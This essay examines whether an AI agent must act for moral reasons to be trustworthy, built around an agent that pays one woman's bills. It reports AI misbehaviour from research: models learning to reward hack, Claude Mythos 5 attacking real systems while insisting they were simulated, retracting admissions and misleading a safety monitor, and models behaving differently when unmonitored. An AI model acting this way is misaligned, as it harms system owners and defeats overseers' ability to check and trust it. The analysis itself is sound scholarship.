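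Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same idea in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. But when it learned to cheat during the programming training, it became even more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

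A model can state a reason, defend it against objections, and still behave as though it had never accepted the reason. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model already associated cheating with bad character. When they used documents to link reward hacking to ethical views that the model did not already associate with it, models that learned to cheat did adopt those views.

The evidence for giving permission is mixed too. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on three sets of bad examples, each with an instruction that made the bad conduct seem acceptable. The models did well on standard questions but misbehaved again when given the same instruction. They could also misbehave when given an instruction that merely resembled the original, even if it meant the opposite. If the models had treated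 the permission as a reason, withdrawing it should have made them behave better. They seem to have responded to the instruction's wording at least as much as to its meaning.

### Training on explanations

Anthropic has tried to teach its models why some conduct is right. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Claude that misbehaved in 22% of tests designed to tempt it into blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%.

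They then produced new examples of the same kind, this time giving the AI model that wrote the assistant's responses extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and to think carefully about the role of AI in the world. The assistant still resisted every temptation, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. The researchers removed the extra instructions before training a model on these responses, and the trained model misbehaved in only about 3% of tests.

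Another set of examples is closer to what the instrumental argument predicts. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant itself never has to resist temptation. Training on three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests, so the model had applied something it learned from users' dilemmas to its own. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

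It is less clear that the trained model learned to respond to reasons. When preparing the advice, Kutasov and colleagues had a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the values and character the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, about 19 times the rate with it. But rewriting may improve an answer's tone, care and thoroughness as well as its reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The tests also reward a model for declining to do something dramatic and harmful, so a model that had learned only to sound principled and avoid drastic steps would pass them too. This is one reason researchers have developed separate tests of moral competence. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack where its training encourages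 it.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

An agent may recognise a reason in one setting and disregard it in another. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during security exercises. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. There was a strong moral reason to leave the systems alone, because they belonged to real people.

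The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the evidence it had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this in about 1% of its steps. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while working on the task.

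Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with different evidence. At one point, the model acknowledged that the systems might be real in about 11% of replays, and in about 88% when the signs of this were stronger. But it kept acting outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its plan every time, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan instead. In other tests, Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing after it had admitted that it might be doing harm. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in 7%.

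Anthropic calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It relied heavily on AI systems to classify the model's answers, so the comparisons between conditions are more dependable than the individual percentages. The other models Anthropic studied closely behaved somewhat differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model carried it out much less often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

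These models' ability to reason contributed to their misbehavior. A defender of the instrumental argument can say that they misbehaved because they did not respond to reasons, and that is true of how they acted, but Mythos 5 used its ability to reason to explain away one sign after another. A rule against touching any system not named in the task would have applied whether or not the systems were real. Anthropic tested something similar by inserting a reminder of which systems the model could touch. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped in 90% of replays, which was more often than it stopped in response to most of the evidence. When the reminder had come three steps earlier, the model stopped in only 40%.

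### When a simple rule does better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule of thumb can outperform methods that weigh much more information if the rule suits its environment. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), he and Henry Brighton explain this with the statistical concepts of bias and variance.

Imagine that the woman's agent has to estimate how likely it is that a demand for money is genuine, and that it has 20 past demands to learn from. One method looks only at whether the disputed payment appears on her bank statement. Another weighs 30 clues, including the letter's tone, its spelling and the day it arrived. Bias is how far a method's estimates would be from the truth on average if it could learn from many different sets of 20 demands. Variance is how much its estimates would change from one set to another. The expected squared error of an estimate is:

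Error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is the unpredictability that no method can remove. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the one-clue method has a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Leaving out noise, its error is 0.02. The 30-clue method has no bias, but with so few demands to learn from, it fits many coincidences as if they were patterns, and its variance is 0.04. Its error is also 0.04, twice that of the one-clue method, even though it uses the same clue and 29 others. If the agent had 80 past demands, both variances would fall to about a quarter. The errors would then be 0.0125 for the one-clue method and 0.01 for the 30-clue method, so the 30-clue method would be slightly better.

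This problem can affect language models even though they learn from far more than 80 examples, because they have few relevant examples for unfamiliar cases. Weighing many considerations is most likely to go wrong in those cases, which are also where the instrumental argument is supposed to favour weighing reasons.

A simple rule contains no check on whether it still suits the circumstances when they change. In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), Gigerenzer argues that much moral behaviour comes from rules of thumb such as accepting the default or doing what one's peers do. Someone who accepts defaults will be an organ donor in a country where people have to opt out, but not in one where they have to opt in. The person follows the same rule in both countries, and whether it leads to good conduct depends on the default each country has set.

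An agent can also have good reasons for following a simple rule. If it knows it is a poor judge of letters, it may decide to rely on the bank statement, as a doctor with little time may decide to use a checklist. Gigerenzer's argument is therefore an objection to weighing everything in every case, which a reasons-responsive agent needn't do. But the agent does need to know when its own judgement is poor, and then keep to its rule even when a cleverly written letter seems to offer a good reason to break it.

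### Agents that can change their minds

An agent that can assess reasons may also assess the moral rules it started with. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, argues that this makes praiseworthy agents less dependable. In the paper's example, a robot called MU14 finds a drunken colleague, Frank, blocking a doorway. It believes that an electric shock would move him, that shocking him would be wrong, and that it should accept this judgement as a guide to action. Podschwadek thinks the robot deserves praise for sparing Frank only if it accepts the judgement for its own sake and could have rejected it.

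An agent that could reject the judgement might do so. Podschwadek expects a capable reasoner to notice that moral rules are incomplete and sometimes conflict. It might then improve the rules or give a little more weight to other considerations, but it might also conclude that the rules are not worth following at all. Manufacturers could try to prevent this by stopping the agent from questioning its moral rules, but it would then be safe without being praiseworthy, because it would be good only in the sense that a sharp knife is good.

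The argument shows that such an agent could abandon morality, but not that it is likely to. If MU14 noticed a gap in its rules about electric shocks, it would still know that a shock would hurt Frank. On Arpaly's view, what matters is whether the robot cares about that, and an agent can care about it without having a complete set of rules. The ability to reject rules can also prevent harm. Huckleberry Finn had learned that it was right to turn Jim in, and he helped Jim only because he was able to depart from that rule. So whether this ability makes an agent more or less reliable depends on whether its own judgement is better than its original rules.

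Other people may try to influence that judgement. A fraudster's letter gives the woman's agent no real reason to pay, but an agent can act only on what it believes, so anyone who can change its beliefs can change what it does. AI systems that don't handle money can be misled too. Anthropic uses AI monitors to check other models' reasoning for signs of misconduct. It tested some of them on the records of the incidents and found that one kind would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that everything was simulated.

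Fraud also affects the break-even example, which treats mistakes as random, because a fraudster can keep trying until one occurs. Suppose the reasons-responsive system accepts only 1% of fraudulent letters. If a fraudster sends it 200 letters, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A system that ignores letters and checks the bank statement would reject all of them.

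Fraudsters can learn to exploit fixed rules too. One might really send the woman £300 from a stolen account and ask for £270 back before the bank reverses the payment. The simple check would find nothing wrong, because the money would appear on her statement. But an agent that considered why a stranger was in a hurry might become suspicious.

Training can make models harder to persuade. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to harmful requests, and some of these instructions tried to make helping seem acceptable. Training on the expanded requests slightly improved models' results on the tests of temptation. But no developer can anticipate every argument, and an agent that refused to listen to any argument would ignore the supplier's letter saying that the woman can keep the money.

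People can let an agent weigh reasons in most matters but keep a few decisions out of its control. The woman could let her agent decide whom she owes, while her bank refuses to send more than £200 to anyone new until she approves the payment herself. A stranger whose wages were mistakenly paid into her account might then wait a day for them, but a fraudster would have to convince her as well as the agent. Because the bank enforces the limit, it would hold even if the agent decided the limit should not apply.

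## If two systems behave equally well, does it matter for trust why they do?

Whether or not an agent that weighs reasons is more reliable than one that follows rules, suppose the woman can choose between two agents that behave identically. One is the claim-weighing agent, which reports the refund because the £270 belongs to the supplier. The other is a copying agent, whose only aim is to work out at each step what the claim-weighing agent would do and do the same. The two would act alike in every situation that could arise, however unlikely, so if one would fall for a fraudster's letter, the other would too. The complete rules imagined earlier, by contrast, covered only the cases that the agent would actually meet.

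If the woman would still be right to trust the claim-weighing agent more, then responding to moral reasons matters to trust for some reason besides robustness. If not, responding to moral reasons is valuable to her only because of the conduct it produces.

### Is the comparison coherent?

Most agents with the wrong motives could not take the copying agent's place, because in some situations they would behave differently from the claim-weighing agent. The reward-trained agent, for example, would keep quiet about a refund if it saw no sign of a reward. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) describes an agent that complies with its designers' values only because they would otherwise modify or destroy it. Its good conduct lasts only while it wants to survive and the designers have power over it. Sekatskaya cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus behaved differently when it inferred that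 nobody was monitoring it. The copying agent avoids this problem because its only aim is to match the claim-weighing agent in every situation.

One could object that anything that always acts as a reasons-responsive agent would act is itself reasons-responsive. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential theory of moral responsibility gives this objection some force. As Todd and Tognazzini (2008) explain in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, the theory holds people responsible for an action only if it comes from a process, or "mechanism", that is their own and responds to reasons. To find out whether it does, we consider other possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to act differently. There are two conditions:

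1. In a range of these situations, the agent recognises the reason, and the range forms an understandable pattern.
2. In at least one of them, the agent acts differently for that reason.

Someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 should be able to see that $5 million would be too much. If he could see this but could not see that $6 million would also be too much, his judgments about price would make no sense together, and he would not be responsible for buying the ticket.

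The second condition is weak because Fischer and Ravizza think a mechanism that can act on one reason can act on any. A bookkeeper could recognise every reason to be honest, act on hardly any of them, and still meet the condition. Such a weak condition makes sense in a theory of blame, because the bookkeeper could have done better, but no client should trust him.

Todd and Tognazzini argue that the first condition also allows serious gaps in the reasons an agent can recognise. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he is incapable of recognising yours. If this pattern is understandable, he is responsible under the theory for slapping you, even though he could not see the reason against it. If it isn't, he is not responsible for slapping someone else either, such as Jessica, whose pain he can recognise as a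 reason. One possible repair is to require that an agent be able to recognise the reason that actually applies. A truster would want this too, because an agent that respects every supplier's claim except one may have an excellent overall pattern and still be a danger to that supplier.

The copying agent behaves well in every case where the claim-weighing agent does, so if responsiveness were only a pattern of conduct, the two would be equally responsive. But Fischer and Ravizza also require that the agent recognise the reason and act for it, and that the same kind of mechanism produce the action each time. If a second program took over whenever a careless agent was about to make a mistake, the two together would never go wrong, but the careless agent might still not recognise any reasons through its own mechanism.

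Cyr and Tognazzini (2024), in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, discuss a case from Yishai Cohen in which what an agent could do changes without any change in her decision-making mechanism. Zoe travels back twenty years and tries to kill her younger self by willing her death. Young Zoe survives by willing the attempt to fail. She could not have let herself die, since there would then have been no older Zoe to attack her, so she seems unable to respond to any reason to do so. If the attacker is instead Amy, an unrelated time traveller, young Zoe could have let herself die, though nothing inside her is different. Cohen concludes that Fischer and Ravizza's theory conflicts with the possibility of time travel. Cyr and Tognazzini think his argument fails, but they find it plausible that whether a decision-making process responds to reasons depends only on what is inside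 the agent. If it does, a pattern of conduct is evidence of responsiveness, and two different processes could produce the same pattern.

This is hard to apply to AI because, as Fleig-Goldstein points out, nobody has a clear way to identify the mechanism behind an AI system's action. Functionalists can still make sense of the comparison, since they define mental states by their causal roles inside a system. Sekatskaya, a functionalist, thinks current reasoning models already meet the criteria for weak reasons-responsiveness. The claim-weighing agent treats the supplier's claim as a reason to report the refund, while the copying agent treats it only as a clue to what another agent would do. A critic could reply that a perfect copying agent would have to run something very like the claim-weighing agent inside itself, and that this inner part would respond to the claim. The copying agent would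 still be using that response as a prediction, much as a crook might correctly predict what an honest neighbour would do.

The agents might also differ in how they see their own conduct. According to Ovenden's *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, Fischer and Ravizza count a mechanism as someone's own only if that person sees themselves as the agent of the actions it produces. The copying agent might not see itself that way.

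*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) argues that responding to moral reasons also requires feeling, so a robot could carry someone's shopping because it was instructed to, but not because their arms ached. Véliz adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. That fairly described most software in 2021, but an agent can now change its plans when told that the supplier has given up its claim. If feeling is necessary and machines lack it, neither of the woman's agents acts for moral reasons. She could then ask the same question about a human bookkeeper and a program that behaves exactly as he would.

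So the comparison between the two systems makes sense on any view that says acting on a reason requires more than conduct. It doesn't make sense on a purely behavioural view, but anyone who holds that view has already accepted that acting on a reason involves nothing beyond conduct.

### Being cared about or respected

The copying agent doesn't care about the woman or the supplier, so Baier would deny that it can be trusted. Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) details what people gain from one another's love, honesty and respect. As Pettit explains in *Restating the claims*, a reply to critics, each of these involves a simpler benefit, such as care, truth-telling or freedom from interference. To give you honesty, someone must not only tell you the truth today but also be disposed to tell it in many other circumstances, including extremely improbable ones, as long as the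 reasons for honesty remain and nothing outweighs them or excuses a lapse. Similarly, a lover who would stop caring for you if you had a name she disliked does not love you now, even if there is almost no chance that you do.

Pettit explains why we care about things that will almost certainly never happen by distinguishing security from probability. When a threat is natural, such as a virus, we want to lower the odds of harm. When the danger depends on someone else's will, we also want protection in case they choose to harm us, however unlikely that is. Suppose one agent mishandles one payment in 1,000 at random, while another mishandles one in 10,000, but always because the customer has complained about the developer. If all the mistakes are equally costly, the second agent's expected losses are a tenth of the first's. Yet the woman has some reason to prefer the first, since the second treats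 her well only if she doesn't complain about the developer.

This difference would not show in an overall error rate, but it is still a difference in conduct, because the agents act differently when customers complain. The copying agent treats the woman exactly as the claim-weighing agent does in every situation, including these, so it gives her the same security.

Pettit's critics Benjamin Ferguson and Sven Nyholm took him to mean that people value love as a means to security. He replies that acting from love constitutes secure care rather than causing it, as antibodies in the blood constitute immunity. He adds that no substitute could do the same, because a passing inclination or social pressure would provide care only while it lasted. Neither point helps to distinguish the woman's two agents. If secure care is all we want, anything that would provide it in every relevant situation is enough.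 Love may involve something more, as Nyholm argues and Pettit accepts, but the extra element is not security. Andric (2019), in *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, rejects Pettit's wider moral theory because it implies very implausible judgements about value, but the distinction between security and probability doesn't depend on that theory.

It would be terrible to discover that an old friend had only ever been copying what a friend would do, even though he had never let you down and never would. You would have lost his affection, which is good in itself but isn't generally part of being trustworthy. The exception is when you trusted him to have that affection. Andrea trusted Ben to go on being her friend, so she could not have been counting on an imitation of friendship.

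Pettit's argument also applies only to protection from something that has a will. He compares someone without free will to a force of nature. If AI agents are like that, the woman only needs her agent to be likely to behave well, but she still needs security against its developer, who could retrain it overnight. Pettit thinks the law should ideally back up respect between people, and legal backing seems sensible here too.

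### Being moved by trust

McGeer and Pettit hold that a truster's evident reliance should influence the person she trusts. When the woman writes that she has stopped opening her bills, the claim-weighing agent may start checking payments twice, and if it does, the copying agent does too. The copying agent would also stay just as careful when nobody could discover a mistake. Trifonov and the frightened employee, by contrast, would each let someone down once the profit or the threat of punishment was gone. McGeer and Pettit's requirement therefore protects the truster only insofar as it makes the trusted party reliable in a wider range of situations.

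She may also want her message to count as a request, and not just as information for calculating how another agent would take it. This is a kind of recognition, close to the respect Pettit describes, and someone could want it even from an agent that already served her perfectly.

In any case, this argument could not show that an agent must act for right-making reasons. The loyal bookkeeper acts because his client trusts him, and he would hide the refund for her just as readily.

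### Answering for what it says and does

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that no machine can stand behind its words. Their argument draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom and has roughly four steps:

1. To assert something is to act, because the speaker commits herself to a claim and takes responsibility for defending it.
2. Machines can't be morally responsible for what they do.
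3. Machines therefore can't assert anything, and what they produce isn't testimony.
4. A machine's output can therefore justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks of the parrot in Brandom's example, which reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from an instrument reading. But when a person says the same words, we can use her claim as a premise and hold her to its consequences, for example that the thing is not green.

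They defend the second step by arguing that a responsible being must be capable of remorse, and that we could never tell a machine's remorse from irritation because it has no expressive face or body. They admit this defence is controversial, but their main argument needs only its conclusion, which most writers on the subject accept, though some do not. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), for example, describes an accommodating position on which an AI system could in principle be a moral agent if its functional organisation were complex enough.

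Brandom also holds that understanding a claim includes being ready to act on it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but does not think of leaving has not understood what he said. Sparrow and Flenady accordingly observe that ChatGPT could explain that red things are coloured but could not stop at a red light. This contrast has weakened now that AI agents can act. The woman's agent can say that the £270 belongs to the supplier and then refuse to spend it. But Sparrow and Flenady's point about responsibility doesn't depend on the contrast.

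If no machine can be responsible, the argument applies equally to the woman's two agents. It gives her no reason to prefer the one that acts for moral reasons, only a reason to want a person who will answer for whichever she chooses. Keshet likewise assigns responsibility to designers, deployers, users and institutions. Sparrow and Flenady allow that the person need not fully understand how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has found it reliable over time. That person then vouches for its reliability, and the woman gains someone who owes her an explanation or her money back. The developer can provide this without changing the agent.

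It is not always fair to demand this of people. If the woman's son recommended the agent but had no way to check its decisions, he might be excused for saying that it had told him a bill was genuine, but the excuse would not justify his belief. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that society can conceal the testimony gap but never close it, because a community may always discover that it was wrong to let someone vouch for a machine.

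The two agents do differ in whether they give their reasons truthfully. Suppose the woman asks each of them why it reported the refund. The claim-weighing agent answers that it acted because the money belongs to the supplier. The copying agent has to give the same answer for its behaviour to match, but it acted for a different reason, so its answer is false. The false answer would never mislead her about what the agent will do next, since it always acts as though the answer were true. But she trusts it to be honest with her, and most people would object to a bookkeeper who lied about his motives even if the lie did them no harm.

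This remaining concern is real but small. The copying agent could remove it by saying that it does whatever an honest bookkeeper would do. It would then answer differently from the other agent but handle her money the same way. Honesty requires an agent to describe its reasons accurately, which it can do whatever those reasons are.

### Judging what nobody specified

No contract covers every case, so the woman has to leave her agent some discretion. She might conclude that the agent must understand what is at stake, because there is no way to measure performance on a task that nobody can specify.

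The copying agent would use its discretion exactly as the claim-weighing agent would, so it would serve her equally well. This argument therefore also reduces to robustness, across the widest possible range of situations. When nobody could have listed the right actions in advance, behaving well can only mean doing what the reasons in each situation favour. An agent that did so everywhere would change its conduct whenever the morally important facts changed. That is the weaker of the two senses of "responsive" in the institutional account of trustworthy AI. Responsiveness in this sense is not just a means to this kind of robustness but what it consists in. Responsiveness in the stronger sense, where the agent changes its conduct because those facts matter morally, is only one way to achieve that robustness.

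Building an agent that weighs people's claims may be the only practical way to get the behavior of one. A developer who can't write a rule for a stranger's wages also can't write down what a claim-weighing agent would do about them, so she could hardly build the copying agent without first building the claim-weighing one. Fleig-Goldstein cites Raphaël Millière's criticism that current training produces "shallow alignment", reinforcing habits such as refusing certain requests without enabling a system to resolve conflicts between norms. Attackers can therefore exploit tensions between, for example, honesty and avoiding harm. A system that could resolve such conflicts would be safer. This is a strong reason to want agents that act for moral reasons, but it concerns how they will behave.

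### The case for reliability alone

On Hawley's theory, the woman's two agents are equally trustworthy if they have the same commitments, because an agent need only meet its commitments, "regardless of motive". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Gambetta among the philosophers who drop the commitment requirement and count willingness from any motive as enough. Margaret Urban Walker also allows many motives, including pride in one's role, an impersonal sense of obligation and even fear of penalties.

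These views gain support because most people in the usual counterexamples would fail someone in some possible situation. When Charlie forgets a dinner, she still turns up because David always invites her to the same one, but she would miss it if he fell ill. D'Cruz's babysitter would neglect the child if her friends came to the house. A defender of reliability can agree that neither is trustworthy and explain why without mentioning motives. But the explanation requires a demanding idea of reliability, which covers situations that will never occur as well as the person's record.

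Hardin thought self-interest could be a basis for trust, but he wrote that he would not trust a fully programmed automaton "in our usual sense", even one designed to discover and serve his interests. He might still rely on it heavily. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes this remark in questioning whether confidence in a system's accuracy is enough for trust. The paper suggests that some people may be uneasy about trusting AI with medical decisions partly because AI has no goodwill towards them.

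That may be true, but patients may also worry that a program will fail them in some unusual case, and it is hard to set that worry aside when imagining a perfect program. Arpaly's reader of scandalous novels is a test case with less to fear. Suppose again that scandalous novels are always good, in every situation one could imagine, and that the reader recommends them to friends. He would still deserve no credit for his literary taste, but this perfect reliability would remove the doubt about trusting his recommendations. His friends could trust them as much as a fine critic's, and would miss nothing by doing so unless they also wanted to discuss the books with him.

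### Which tasks call for something more?

Clark (2024) argues that trustworthiness takes many forms because people are vulnerable in different ways, and that different dealings call for different forms. This seems right for AI. The woman needs the agent that pays her bills to act well in every situation it might meet, including unlikely ones, and to tell her the truth about itself. The supplier needs it to return his money. Neither of them needs an agent that acts for the right reasons if they can get all this from one that doesn't.

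Other tasks need someone to answer for the outcome. Sparrow and Flenady discuss software that predicts crime. Experts may be able to confirm that it works reliably, but if the police use it to justify arrests in a minority community with a history of excessive policing, they must also justify that use to the people it affects. A more conscientious program could not do this for them. Companies that sell AI agents have a similar duty. Clark thinks a special obligation arises when someone offers her own reliability as a reason for others to rely on her, and a company more or less does this when it advertises an agent that pays bills.

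Moral advice is a less obvious case. If the woman asks whether to forgive her sister, the copying agent and the claim-weighing agent will give her the same advice and arguments. She can assess those arguments herself, so their source hardly matters. She might reasonably want more from an adviser who claimed to sympathise with her, because she would then be relying on the sympathy as well as the advice.

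Companionship is the clearest case in which trust depends on more than good behavior. A lonely person may trust an AI companion to care about her, and if it doesn't, her trust is not well-grounded even if the companion is never unkind. Véliz's argument implies that no machine without feelings could care about her in this way. Developers can avoid inviting such trust by not having their systems claim to feel affection. The same applies to household agents, since one that signs its messages "your friend" may lead its owner to rely on it for more than correct accounts.

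## What evidence would warrant trust in an AI system?

The woman may need only that her bill-paying agent behave well in every situation it could meet and tell the truth about itself. But she will see it act in only a few of those situations. For her trust to be justified, and not just well-grounded, she needs evidence about how it would behave in the rest.

### The limits of a good record

Suppose an AI system has made 1,000 decisions without a mistake. If its chance of a mistake on each decision is p, and the decisions are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The record therefore rules out a higher error rate with 95% confidence. For n decisions without a mistake, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ n at the same confidence level.

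She might be happy with an error rate of 0.3%. But if only 10 of the 1,000 cases were unfamiliar, a perfect score on those 10 rules out only error rates above about 26% on unfamiliar cases. The calculation also assumes that no update has changed the agent and that future cases will resemble past ones, which a fraudster will try to prevent.

Developers can run far more tests than any customer, but the extra tests don't help if the agent can tell when it is being tested, because an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass them all. Claude 3 Opus has behaved differently when it thought nobody was monitoring it. Believing that a situation is a test can also make behaviour worse, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems while telling itself they were simulated. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar mentions this problem, known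 as evaluation awareness, as an obstacle to testing whether models would help people evade the orders of illegitimate regimes.

### Moral performance and moral competence

If researchers knew why a system behaved well, they might be able to predict its behavior in untested cases. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. The rule-following agent and the claim-weighing agent perform equally well when they report the refund, but only the claim-weighing agent is morally competent.

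Haas and colleagues give three reasons for wanting to know whether a model is competent. The first is to predict how it will perform. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches, they think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform well at scale. That would matter before a hospital let a model decide who receives an organ transplant. The second is to support public trust, which they hope to do by showing how and why a model responds as it does. The third is to decide whether praise, blame and other moral attributions are appropriate.

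They also describe three obstacles to testing for competence. One, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having any stable commitments, as *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains. Models have learned from text that includes the standard moral dilemmas and expert commentary on them, so a good answer may be a remembered one. Models may also tell users what they want to hear, which *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* traces to training that rewards agreement with users' beliefs.

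Haas and colleagues propose questions that models are unlikely to have seen and for which a familiar answer would be wrong. In one example, artificial insemination within a family makes a man the half-brother of the child he is raising. A model that relied on the case's resemblance to incest might condemn it, although no incest has taken place. A competent model would consider how the arrangement might affect the people involved. Haas and colleagues also want testers to repeat each question in different words and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to reply briefly or choose from a list.

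The second obstacle is moral multidimensionality. Many considerations can affect what is right, and their importance depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest varying many details of each scenario, both morally relevant and irrelevant, to see which ones change the model's answer. The woman could test her agent this way by changing the facts about the refund.

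The last obstacle is pluralism, since moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life. Most people would agree about the £270, but they might disagree about whether the agent should let the woman's adult son see her accounts. Haas and colleagues think addressing this may eventually require a global effort to develop tests for different cultures.

The copying agent, which only imitates the claim-weighing agent, would pass all these tests. The tests can show that a model's answers change with the morally relevant facts, but not that the model cares about those facts.

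### Can the same evidence serve all three purposes?

A measure of competence is useful for prediction if it forecasts conduct, even if no one understands why it does. Researchers could test whether a measure does this by scoring several models for competence and later comparing the scores with how the models behaved on new tasks. The result is uncertain, because the experiments on training models with explanations gave only mixed support to the idea that models which respond to reasons behave better in new situations.

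Public trust requires evidence that outsiders can examine, but this conflicts with the need to test a system on questions it hasn't seen. Once testers publish a question, developers may train on it, deliberately or not. An independent body could keep the questions secret while they are in use and publish them afterwards, but until then the public would have to trust that body.

Evidence can also persuade people without justifying their trust. May told UAB Reporter that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to the reasoning in the *New York Times* ethics column. He thinks researchers who infer moral expertise from such results assume too much, because plausible-sounding advice is not enough to show expertise.

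Moral attributions depend on questions that tests of judgement can't answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. A model could identify every relevant consideration and still have no concern for anyone. Equally, proof that a model had experiences might support praising it, but the woman still wouldn't know whether it could spot a forged letter.

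| Purpose | What the evidence must show | What could mislead people |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How the system will behave in untested cases | Good scores on questions it has seen or recognises as tests |
| Public trust | The same, in a form that outsiders can check | A persuasive explanation that leaves out the real cause of its conduct |
| Moral attributions | What moves the system, and whether it is the kind of thing that can deserve praise or blame | Good conduct that a copying agent could match |

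One test can contribute to all three, but passing it may be enough for one purpose and not for another. The woman mainly needs predictions from people whose evidence she has reason to believe.

### Noticing what matters

An agent that handles someone's post has to notice which facts matter morally before it can respond to them. Most published test cases make this much easier, because they leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" and "lie" that make the moral issue obvious.

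Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six language models with people who had no training in ethics. For each of 12 short cases, both had to:

1. identify the morally relevant features,
2. say how important each one was,
3. give the moral reasons connected with it,
4. combine these reasons into a judgement, and
5. say what further information would help.

Other people, almost 600 in each of two experiments, then compared the answers in pairs. The researchers used these choices to give each system a score, β, with the untrained people's score fixed at 0. The chance that a judge would prefer a system's answer to the human one is then:

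Chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β)

In the first experiment, which used published cases, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. On identifying relevant features, GPT-4o scored 0.33, which means judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14, or about 53%.

In the second experiment, the team used new cases, removed the morally loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Claude's score for identifying features fell to −0.35, so judges would prefer its answer only about 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than people, while the other three models did about as well as people. Professional philosophers, whom the team added to this experiment, did no better than untrained people on any task.

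The irrelevant details may not have caused the models' decline, because the second experiment also used new cases, and most of its judges lived in Britain rather than North America. In both experiments, the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer, which gave people an advantage. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the judges.

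Lazar and three of the same colleagues have since run a much larger test that largely supersedes this result. They generated more than 4,000 cases, kept 1,000, and asked newer models to identify the morally relevant features. They then added irrelevant details, other distractions or a surrounding chat transcript. The models still picked out much the same features, although one very small model did much worse with the additions. Lazar concludes that this skill is more or less solved for short written cases. But the test compared each model's answers with its own earlier ones, so it did not penalize a model for missing the same feature both times. The researchers also told the models to look for moral features, whereas nobody tells the woman's agent which of the month's letters contains a moral problem.

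Other tests have also underestimated models. In a project called MoReBench, philosophers wrote detailed criteria for judging moral analyses, and the best models' analyses scored 60% to 70%. When Lazar's team had models write the criteria instead, the models scored as high as 89%. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026) reports that twelve leading models scored low on applying moral principles, but that the task's format and framing accounted for much of this.

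Skill at analysing cases is not enough for trust, as the Mythos 5 incident showed. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. He thinks the two are more likely to go together in an agent whose judgements are coherent, meaning that they make sense as a whole. An incoherent agent's judgements in familiar cases are weak evidence of what it will do in strange ones.

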